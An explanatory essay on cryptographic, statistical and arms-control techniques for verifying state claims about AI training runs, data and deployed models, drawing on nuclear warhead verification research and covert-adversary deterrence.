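# Cryptographic and machine-learning techniques for verifying claims about AI training and models

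## What must a state prove about its AI, and what must it keep secret?

Verification, in arms control and now in AI governance, means checking that a party to an agreement has done what it says it has done. For AI, this covers claims about how a developer trained a model, what data it used, how the model scores on tests and which model actually answers users' questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, adds that the check must not compromise the security of the AI system or expose proprietary information. This condition is what makes verification hard. In the terms of cryptography, the prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, while the verifier checks the evidence and may also want to learn the prover's secrets.

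Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of training runs, and one of them then claims that it trained its newest model with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations and only on a specified dataset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of the same form ("fewer than X operations") as an example of something states might check.

A minister can sign such a statement, but the signature proves only who made the claim. A state that has exceeded the ceiling also has good reason to sign, since it can then continue while its rival holds back. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

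The prover could instead hand over everything: the model, the data, the code and the logs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the risk of doing so as the copy problem. Whoever receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and no technical barrier stops them from passing it on or misusing it. A rival with the finished model's files can run it, remove its safeguards and train it further without paying for the original run. Even after full disclosure, someone still has to check the claim. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run built for full public audit, but ordinary hardware cannot check the entire run, so the project relies on a collective system of verification.

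Calls for something between these two courses grew louder in 2026, starting inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, on the grounds that a company that did so alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces passages that apply the same reasoning to countries.

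Governments have gone less far. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding, and notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of this obliges either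 state to prove anything about a model. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that they are available if the two governments come to want them.

### What happens in a training run

A large AI model consists of weights: numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, whose values training sets. A run usually starts from random weights and repeats one operation a great many times. In each training step the program takes a batch of data, has the model predict something about it (for a language model, the next fragment of a word, or token), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Leaving refinements aside:

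new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to each weight. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The training transcript consists of the checkpoints, data, code, settings and random seeds (the numbers that determine every random choice in the run). Inference is using the finished model to produce answers.

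The unit in which people count all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The model spends about two operations per weight on each prediction and about four on working out the correction. A model with 10^12 weights and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of data therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just inside the ceiling. The ceiling itself is large. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take roughly 7,900 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips would take about three months.

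An exact total of operations may seem harmless, but a rival that also knows the number of tokens can use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information about location or computing capacity can reveal other things of strategic value. Disclosing only an upper bound is safer, but a rival that knows the model was trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens can still infer from "fewer than 10^26 operations" that it has at most about 1.1 × 10^12 weights.

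### Fixing the evidence in advance

Much of what follows depends on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but no practical way has been published to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a very different hash. A prover can therefore commit to a file by handing over its hash, without showing the file to anyone. If the prover later alters the file, it will no longer match the hash.

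Suppose a dataset has four files, A, B, C and D. The prover attaches a secret random number to each file and hashes the result, which gives four strings a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get p, c and d together to get q, and p and q together to get a single string, the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. On the day training starts, the prover gives the verifier only the root.

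Months later the verifier asks to see file C. The prover supplies C, its random number, and the two strings d and p. The verifier hashes C with the random number to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the root it already holds. If the prover had swapped C for a more innocent file, the two would differ. The verifier sees only C and learns nothing about the contents of the other three files. Even with a billion files, each check needs only about 30 strings, which total less than a kilobyte.

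Without the random numbers, the verifier could hash any public document and check whether the result equals d. Such guesses would often succeed, because training sets consist largely of public text.

However, the root shows only that the prover held these four files, in this form, on that day. The prover may also have trained on a fifth file, or may never have used C.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

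Suppose the prover also promises that its dataset contains no papers on making viruses more dangerous. The verifier, who holds the root, picks 300 files at random and reads them. If 1 per cent of the files are such papers, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

Cryptographers judge such a check by two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover's evidence passes, as it always does here. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability. The 5 per cent is a soundness figure, and it holds only for a prover that cheats on at least 1 per cent of the files. The check would almost certainly miss one forbidden paper among a billion, so a soundness figure is of little use without the amount of cheating it refers to.

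By now, the verifier has also read 300 of the prover's files. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the textbook illustration, the prover has a red ball and a green ball, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides both balls behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times running is about one in a million. The verifier already knows the right answer in each round, so they learn only that the colours differ, not which ball is red. The versions proposed for AI use equations about a computation instead of balls.

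### The claims that recur

Most proposals for verifying AI deal with one or more of six kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the prover wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | We trained this model with fewer than 10^26 operations | The exact total, the number of weights, the efficiency of its chips and code |
| Data used or excluded | The training set holds no papers on enhancing viruses | The files, their sources and the proportions of the mixture |
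| Procedure followed | We carried out the agreed safety training before release | Code, settings and unpublished methods |
| Model deployed | The model now answering users is the one the inspectors tested | The weights, and users' questions and answers |
| Test score | The model scores below Y on a test of weapons knowledge | The weights, and often the model's answers |
| Descent | Our model does not derive from yours | The weights and the history of the run |

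The rows overlap. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule: the verifier must establish which models, data and code a developer used, then run the desired test on them. A test score means little if the prover can show examiners one model and deploy another. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the edit problem: the recipient of an approved model cannot tell by looking at it whether somebody has modified it since the audit. The verifier must also keep its test questions secret, because a prover that sees them beforehand can train its model on them.

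The table does not include the claim "Our model is safe." The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. The claims in the table are technical stand-ins, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, for example, may still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat whether a given technical rule serves its political purpose as a separate question.

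All six kinds of claim concern a declared run, meaning a training run or deployment that the prover has reported. A state could give a flawless proof about its declared run while a second cluster, unknown to any inspector, trained a model ten times larger. Showing that no other run exists requires evidence about a country's buildings, chips and electricity. Baker and colleagues divide this into accounting for everything that known AI data centres do and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Both tasks call for inspection and intelligence as well as mathematics. A hidden run could also make the opening claim about the model false, even if the declared run's count of operations were correct, because the declared run could have started from weights that the hidden run had already trained.

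### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues offer a vocabulary for specifying what a check should reveal. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen flow of information: who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. Examples include the secret ballot, which is ancient, and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a suitcase without revealing what is in it.

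Documents usually reveal more than the fact they are needed to prove. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also shows their name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would not be convincing. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. The transcript of a training run has the same problem on a much larger scale, because the entries that would confirm the number of operations are mixed in with the data, code and weights. A trusted inspector could read it all, but would then hold every secret and need oversight too, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. Rival powers may also find it hard to find an inspector at all. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that states may see foreign evaluators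 on their soil as an intrusion and a cover for espionage.

The framework breaks a flow of information into five parts. For the claim about 10^26 operations they come out as follows.

*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without seeing it. The transcript goes into the check, but the verifier sees neither the transcript nor any intermediate result. Candidate tools include homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data; secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other; and secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Tlaie and Farrell judged homomorphic encryption far from ready for modern language models and thought enclaves the most promising, though they did not know whether enclaves could handle billions of weights. There is now much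 less reason for that doubt. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes enclave tests of a Google model in which the testers never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts.

*Output privacy* means that the recipient cannot infer the inputs from the result. Here the result should be only yes or no, because a figure such as 9.02 × 10^25 would help a rival calculate the number of weights.

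*Input verification* establishes that the inputs to the check are genuine. A "yes" is worthless if the prover supplied the transcript of some smaller run, so the verifier needs a firm link between the transcript, the root of the dataset and the weights of the model in question. Trask and colleagues think input verification is the most promising and least used part of the toolkit. They are surely right in the case of a driving licence, because a signature from the issuing office proves it is genuine. Rival states have no such office, and the prover itself produces every document in the transcript, so its signature on them is no better evidence than its word. Input verification is probably the hardest of the five parts for the opening claim.

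*Output verification* establishes that the computation ran as agreed, meaning that the program added up the operations and compared the sum with 10^26 rather than just printing "yes".

*Flow governance* determines who may change the arrangement, for instance by lowering the threshold, asking a second question or reusing the transcript next year. An older equivalent is a deposit box that opens only with several keys. Secure multi-party computation can do something similar in software by requiring both states' consent before any question runs.

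### When the permitted answer leaks

A serious objection is that a verifier who can repeat a question can learn a secret from permitted answers. Suppose the verifier can choose the threshold and already knows that the total lies between 10^25 and 10^26. Asking whether the total is below 5.5 × 10^25 halves the range. Ten such questions narrow it to a band about 9 × 10^22 wide, roughly a thousandth of the original range, and dividing by the number of tokens then gives a close estimate of the number of weights. This could happen even if every answer came with a perfect zero-knowledge proof, because the guarantee covers each proof separately and doesn't limit what the verifier can infer from the answers together.

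Tlaie and Farrell list a more general form of this among the threats to remote testing. An adversary queries a model systematically to copy its behaviour or reconstruct its components. This works best where the interface returns detailed answers and doesn't limit the number of queries. The attack needs only the resources of a hobbyist, the lowest level on their five-level scale of attackers' resources.

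The standard technical remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no result depends much on any single record. For two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any given outcome may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a small ε means strong protection. Ten answers at ε each have a combined ε of at most 10ε, so the parties can set a total limit and stop when they reach it. This suits a hospital protecting individual patients, but it suits a state less well because the secrets in a training run are mostly totals and recipes, which belong to no single record. Noise strong enough to hide a total would also make a yes-or-no answer unreliable when that total is near the ceiling.

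The remaining, cruder remedy is to fix three things before the first transcript is submitted: the question, the threshold and the number of times anyone may ask. This works, but the verifier cannot then ask a further question when an answer looks odd unless the prover agrees.

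## How can nuclear warheads be verified without revealing their design?

Since the early 1990s, nuclear weapons specialists have been trying to build a check that gives only a yes-or-no result. A state presents a sealed container and claims that it holds a real warhead, which the state will then dismantle to meet a treaty limit. Inspectors from the other state must confirm the claim without learning what the warhead is made of or how its parts are arranged. The warhead's owner is the prover, and the inspectors act for the verifier.

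Past treaties mostly avoided verifying warheads. The US–Russian New START treaty relied on checking missiles and other delivery vehicles instead (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). Silos, submarines and bombers are easy to count. A treaty that covers warheads in storage can't rely on counting delivery vehicles, and a state could gain an advantage by dismantling fakes while keeping the real weapons.

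Vavrek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fake warhead. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but uses a cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapons-grade. The two grades differ in their proportions of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. A geometric hoax has the right materials in a useless shape, such as rough slabs instead of a precise shell.

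### Attributes and templates

In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a list of properties that every warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument checks each one. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the prover knows exactly which fakes will pass. The list may itself be secret, because it has to describe real warheads.

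In the template approach, the instrument compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. This catches many fakes that would satisfy a short list of attributes, and it can distinguish types of warhead. However, somebody must first establish that the reference is genuine. If the instrument stores a measurement of the reference, that record also needs protection.

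### Information barriers

Either approach normally involves measuring radiation in enough detail to reveal something about the design. The first solution was the information barrier, a set of electronics that analyses the full measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked together on such a system. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that this Trilateral Initiative aimed to find out what the IAEA would need in order to accept and monitor warheads or their components. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the instrument, called AVNG, was to check three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. Smith writes in *AVNG* that all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for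 the final system, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. The Initiative ended for political reasons before any of this entered use. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for it, recounts that elections brought new leaders to both states, and that the incoming administrations declared the Initiative a success and withdrew.

The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project of this kind to include a state without nuclear weapons. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the project's two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapon material, and the other was designed to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The partners used a simple 8-bit processor for the second device and published its software and circuit diagrams.

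Even with an open design, neither side could be sure that the actual box was trustworthy. If the prover builds it, a hidden switch could turn on the green light whatever the container holds, and if the inspectors build it, a hidden memory or transmitter could give them the measurement. Even if they design it together, both sides must confirm that the unit in the room matches the drawings. The prover has to confirm that it leaks nothing (certification), and the inspectors have to confirm that its readings are real (authentication). These demands conflict after the measurement, when the inspectors may want to take the box apart but the prover has most reason to keep it, because it has just recorded secret information.

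Kütt and Glaser conclude that nobody has demonstrated a viable inspection system with an information barrier after thirty years of research. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever satisfactorily prove that such electronics have no hidden functions. AI chips made by a rival could also contain hidden functions, and they are vastly more complex than the processors in these devices.

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around an Apple IIe computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, and hobbyists have mapped all of its roughly 4,200 transistors, whereas a modern chip has billions. The processor's designers could not have planned a back door for a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype sorts gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those of a template, which takes two to three minutes. It distinguished subtly different arrangements of laboratory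 radiation sources. The two circuit cards that connect the detector to the computer are new, so age does not rule out a back door in them, although Kütt and Glaser published their schematics.

### A measurement that never records the secret

In *Nature* in 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different approach, which is to design the measurement so that its result contains nothing secret. Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals still match, without learning how many marbles came from the bags.

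The warhead version replaces buckets with bubble detectors, tubes of gel full of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron disturbs a droplet, it boils into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics, and they add up bubbles from several exposures. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure:

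1. The inspectors pick a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. Both sides seal it and the test item in containers and keep watch over them on the way to the inspection facility.
2. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the neutron beam.
3. The inspectors announce the angles and detector positions they want.
4. The prover, who knows the design, works out the count N_exp that a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, it exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds N_max − N_exp bubbles. It prepares two such sets and covers them so that nobody can read them.
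5. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
6. The neutron source irradiates both objects, and both sides count the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,000, there are three detector positions, and the fake warhead has a less opaque metal in the part that covers position 2.

| Bubbles | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a genuine warhead (secret) | 400 | 250 | 700 |
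| Preloaded by the prover (secret) | 600 | 750 | 300 |
| Final count, genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Produced by the fake | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Final count, fake | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

Random counts typically differ from their average by about its square root, which here is about 32. A surplus of 150 is nearly five times that, so the inspectors can detect the fake. A genuine warhead gives counts of about 1,000 everywhere, as the inspectors already expected, so they learn nothing about its design.

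A cheating prover could preload one set of detectors with 600 bubbles at position 2, so that the fake also gives 1,000. But the reference needs the ordinary set, and the prover doesn't know which set the inspectors will use for which item. If they swap the sets, the reference shows 850 and the fake 1,150. The prover avoids detection with probability 1 in 2 in one round and 1 in 32 over five rounds. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round.

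The random scatter in the total count must not reveal the secret either. If the prover could place exactly 750 bubbles in a detector, only the 250 from the measurement would vary, so the total would vary by about 16 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough results could infer the secret 250 from that scatter. Preloading with a neutron source avoids this because the preload has its own random scatter, so the total varies just as it would with no object in the beam.

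Glaser and colleagues simulated replacing the tungsten rings of an unclassified test object with lead, setting N_max to 1,000. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the swap less than 1 per cent of the time when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine items for retesting.

### Tests with steel, aluminium and uranium

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version at Princeton, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They fired 14 MeV neutrons at two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, which sat under a hood in front of a row of seven bubble detectors. They tested one item identical to the reference and four altered ones, combining ten exposures per item to reach an N_max of 1,191.

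The identical item gave a P value of 0.47, so chance alone would produce deviations at least as large about half the time. Swapping the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one gave P values of 3 × 10^−16 or less. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was much harder to detect, at P = 0.013. A test with a 1 per cent alarm threshold would have missed it. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

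They also calculated how likely a prover is to escape detection if it presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference. If a mismatched detector set passes 10 per cent of the time, the probability in a single round is 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10, or 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers this probability. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Fast-neutron measurements also distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a hoax made with different isotopes could pass unless inspectors add measurements at other energies. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), and Vavrek and colleagues carried out its core measurement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs photons at a few precise energies,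 which differ between isotopes, and then re-emits them.

A beam of photons with a broad range of energies passes through the warhead, where each isotope removes photons at specific energies. The remaining photons hit a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the prover, and detectors record what the foil emits. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's uranium-238 signal. Inspectors don't know the amounts in the foil, so they cannot readily calculate the amounts in the warhead, but they can compare the signal with that from a reference warhead measured with the same foil.

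Vavrek and colleagues used depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic to represent a genuine warhead. For the hoaxes, they replaced the uranium with lead, matching the mass per unit area to within 1 per cent. The alarm threshold was 3 standard deviations. The three complete swaps scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and a swap of half the uranium scored 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day scored 1.7. Each measurement took about an hour.

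Real warheads are thicker, and the important isotopes give weaker signals. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle, while their hardest plutonium case would take about five hours. They did not test geometric hoaxes. They also acknowledge that the method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the whole spectrum and might combine several signals to solve for the unknowns. Adding plates of secret thickness to the warhead would limit inspectors to an upper bound on those unknowns. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) later showed experimentally that neutron resonances can respond to isotopes and geometry together.

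### The reference warhead and other open problems

None of these experiments involved a real warhead. Princeton University (2016) listed several unresolved questions, including how to use neutron beams safely on actual weapons and how to obtain and confirm the reference.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, reviewed the *Nature* protocol. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praise the inspectors' last-minute choice, which they think could be valuable with almost any detector. But they note that the protocol proves only that the objects match, so every item could pass and still be equivalent to an empty container. They saw no way to avoid needing an authenticated warhead at every inspection, kept under guard between inspections.

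The usual proposal for obtaining a genuine reference warhead is that inspectors visit a randomly chosen launch site unannounced and select a warhead from a missile on active duty. The reasoning is strong, since a state that armed its missiles with dummies would weaken its own deterrent. Vavrek and colleagues still consider how to authenticate the reference an open question, because a full answer depends on classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

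Marleau and colleagues' other main worry is that a failed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The secrecy depends on the preload and the measurement cancelling out, so a slightly misaligned container would leave an outline of the warhead's edges. If the neutron source failed to start, the detectors would show the entire preload. Small errors could also add up over many inspections. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film, letting the prover check the detectors in private, and comparing them with the photographs once the prover releases them. This would expose tampering, but the prover could still refuse to release an inconvenient result.

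### How far the comparison with AI holds

The order of steps in warhead verification transfers well to AI. The prover fixes its evidence, the verifier then chooses at random what to test, and the result contains only what both agreed to disclose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes the same sequence for data centres, with hashes in place of covered detectors. It also avoids the need for chips that both sides trust, since the only parts both must trust are analog ones that both can inspect. Arms control researchers have also borrowed from cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data.

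Models are easier to match than warheads. Genuine warheads of one type differ slightly, so the parties must negotiate a tolerance, whereas exact copies of a model's weights have the same hash. But a warhead design can stay in service for decades, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Each update changes the hash, whether it corrects a trivial fault or adds a dangerous ability, so the inspectors must examine the new version.

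A more serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Replacing a dismantled warhead takes scarce material, but a developer can delete weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A model with 10^12 weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Leaked weights are also worse than a leaked warhead design, because a rival can run the weights as they are but would still have to build the weapon.

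Model weights have no physical signature either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. One tool she thinks could soon transfer to AI is a database of published information, which requires no access to secrets.

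*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic, largely because it looks at chips instead of weights. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can locate and count. Baker argues that preparation, including secure and private ways to inspect the chips, would reduce the main obstacles to a level that states have managed before. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other station 30 monitors outside missile assembly plants. Nuclear arms control is a stronger precedent for counting chips than for checking what they computed, since nuclear inspectors could measure the regulated material directly.

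According to Baker's review of the record, in about 50 years no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA did not detect them through those safeguards until it or others had evidence from elsewhere.

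## How strong must proof be between states that distrust each other?

In a warhead inspection, the owner may be passing off a fake and the inspectors may be trying to learn the design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case of both threats for AI. The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. It owns the chips and wants to break the agreement undetected. The verifier is another government working with its own companies, and it wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data as well as obtain evidence. Both have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world, and either can build a copy of the verification equipment at home and practise on it in secret.

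According to the draft, the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, because the weights and hardware match what the prover declared and only the requests are illicit.

Much academic work on verifying machine learning deals with milder disputes, in which the parties can go to court. In one, a customer pays a cloud company to train or run a model and suspects the company of doing less work than it charges for. The customer chose the model and the data, so it knows what computation the company should have done. In another, a developer accuses someone of copying its model and produces training records to show who made it. A thief gains little by forging such records if the forgery costs as much as training the model honestly. That reasoning fails for a state, which may be willing to pay for both a forbidden training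 run and an honest one as a decoy.

### Semi-honest, malicious and covert adversaries

Cryptographers classify adversaries by how far they will depart from the agreed protocol. A semi-honest adversary follows every step but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious adversary may do anything. Aumann and Lindell point out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that efficient protocols can protect against semi-honest adversaries, but that this protection suits only parties that essentially trust each other. Protection against malicious adversaries was possible in principle, but very few of the protocols at the time were efficient.

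They therefore defined a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation. Their definition gives each protocol a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. The probability has to be per attempt, because if a party cheats in one run out of a hundred, even a perfect protocol exposes it in only 1 per cent of runs.

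In their own protocol, one party must send the other an encrypted program, and could tamper with it. So it sends two versions, and the recipient opens one at random to check it and uses the other. A sender that has tampered with one version is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten versions, ε rises to 9/10, as with Alice's ten pairs of buckets in the marble example. In its simplest form, the two-version protocol takes only twice the work of one that is safe against semi-honest parties alone.

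Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed. A party that accepts the risk of being caught may learn the other side's secrets or distort the result.

### When deterrence works and when it fails

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to treaties. The agreement deters cheating if

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the expected gain. If cheating would bring a gain of 10 and exposure would cost 50, p must be above 20 per cent. Long-running violations are easier to deter, because the cheat must stay hidden throughout. A 5 per cent chance of detection each week, independent from week to week, adds up to 93 per cent over a year (1 − 0.95^52).

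The condition fails when a single success is decisive. Suppose a government believes that one secret training run would give it a lasting military lead worth 200, and that it would still lose 50 if exposed. Then p would have to exceed 4, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even certain detection would not deter that government, although early detection might give its rival time to respond. The condition also fails if the government already plans to leave the treaty, since it would then lose little from exposure. And it depends on the cheating state's own estimate of p. A state that has rehearsed an attack a hundred times on a replica may believe p is close to zero, whether or not it is.

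Deterrence is weakest against theft by the verifier, because a verifier caught copying the weights still has them, whereas a prover caught running a forbidden workload can be made to stop. A 95 per cent chance of detection may therefore be enough to deter the prover from cheating but far too low to protect the prover's secrets. The draft's design does not let confidential data leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

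### How many checks are enough

The verifier who read 300 files from a dataset was using a general formula. Divide a training transcript into segments and suppose that the prover has falsified a fraction f of them. A segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k independent picks, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

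1 − (1 − f)^k

In that example, f is 1 per cent and k is 300, so this is 95 per cent. When f is small, reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/f checks.

| Share of segments falsified | Checks needed for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The number of random checks needed to detect a given rate of misreporting does not depend on the size of the transcript. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, rely on this in a design that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre. They calculate that 3,200 checks would detect 0.1 per cent misreporting with 96 per cent confidence.

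The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every false segment it checks. If it recognises them only half the time, the probability that the 300 checks detect the cheating falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

A cheat that needs only one false segment is much harder to catch. If the transcript has 100,000 segments, checking 300 of them at random gives a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the false one. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have to check 95 per cent of the segments. A prover could use one false segment to swap in weights from a hidden run, then train honestly from there. Sampling works only if something else forces the prover to falsify many segments, or if the verifier knows which segments are dangerous and always checks those.

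The prover must give the verifier the root of its Merkle tree, which commits it to the transcript, before it learns which 300 segments the verifier will examine. Otherwise, it could make those 300 genuine and falsify the rest, and the checks would detect nothing.

Neither side should choose the sample alone, because the verifier might pick the segments that reveal most about the prover's methods. Instead, each side can commit to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Whoever reveals last could refuse to do so after seeing that the result is unwelcome, so the rules must treat a refusal as a failed check.

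Computing the sample from the root itself would make this exchange unnecessary, but it would also let the prover cheat. The prover could change one of the random numbers in its tree, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this in private until the sample missed every false segment. If each sample has a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

### False alarms and attribution

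Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol never accuse an honest party. A protocol can meet this requirement in theory but not in a real data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a mismatched hash may come from covert cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or software that misjudged an unusual case, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

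The system described in the draft would screen millions of workloads a day. At two million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 730 false alarms a year. If real cheating caused three more alarms, fewer than 1 in 200 would be genuine. A verifier that treated every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The draft cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

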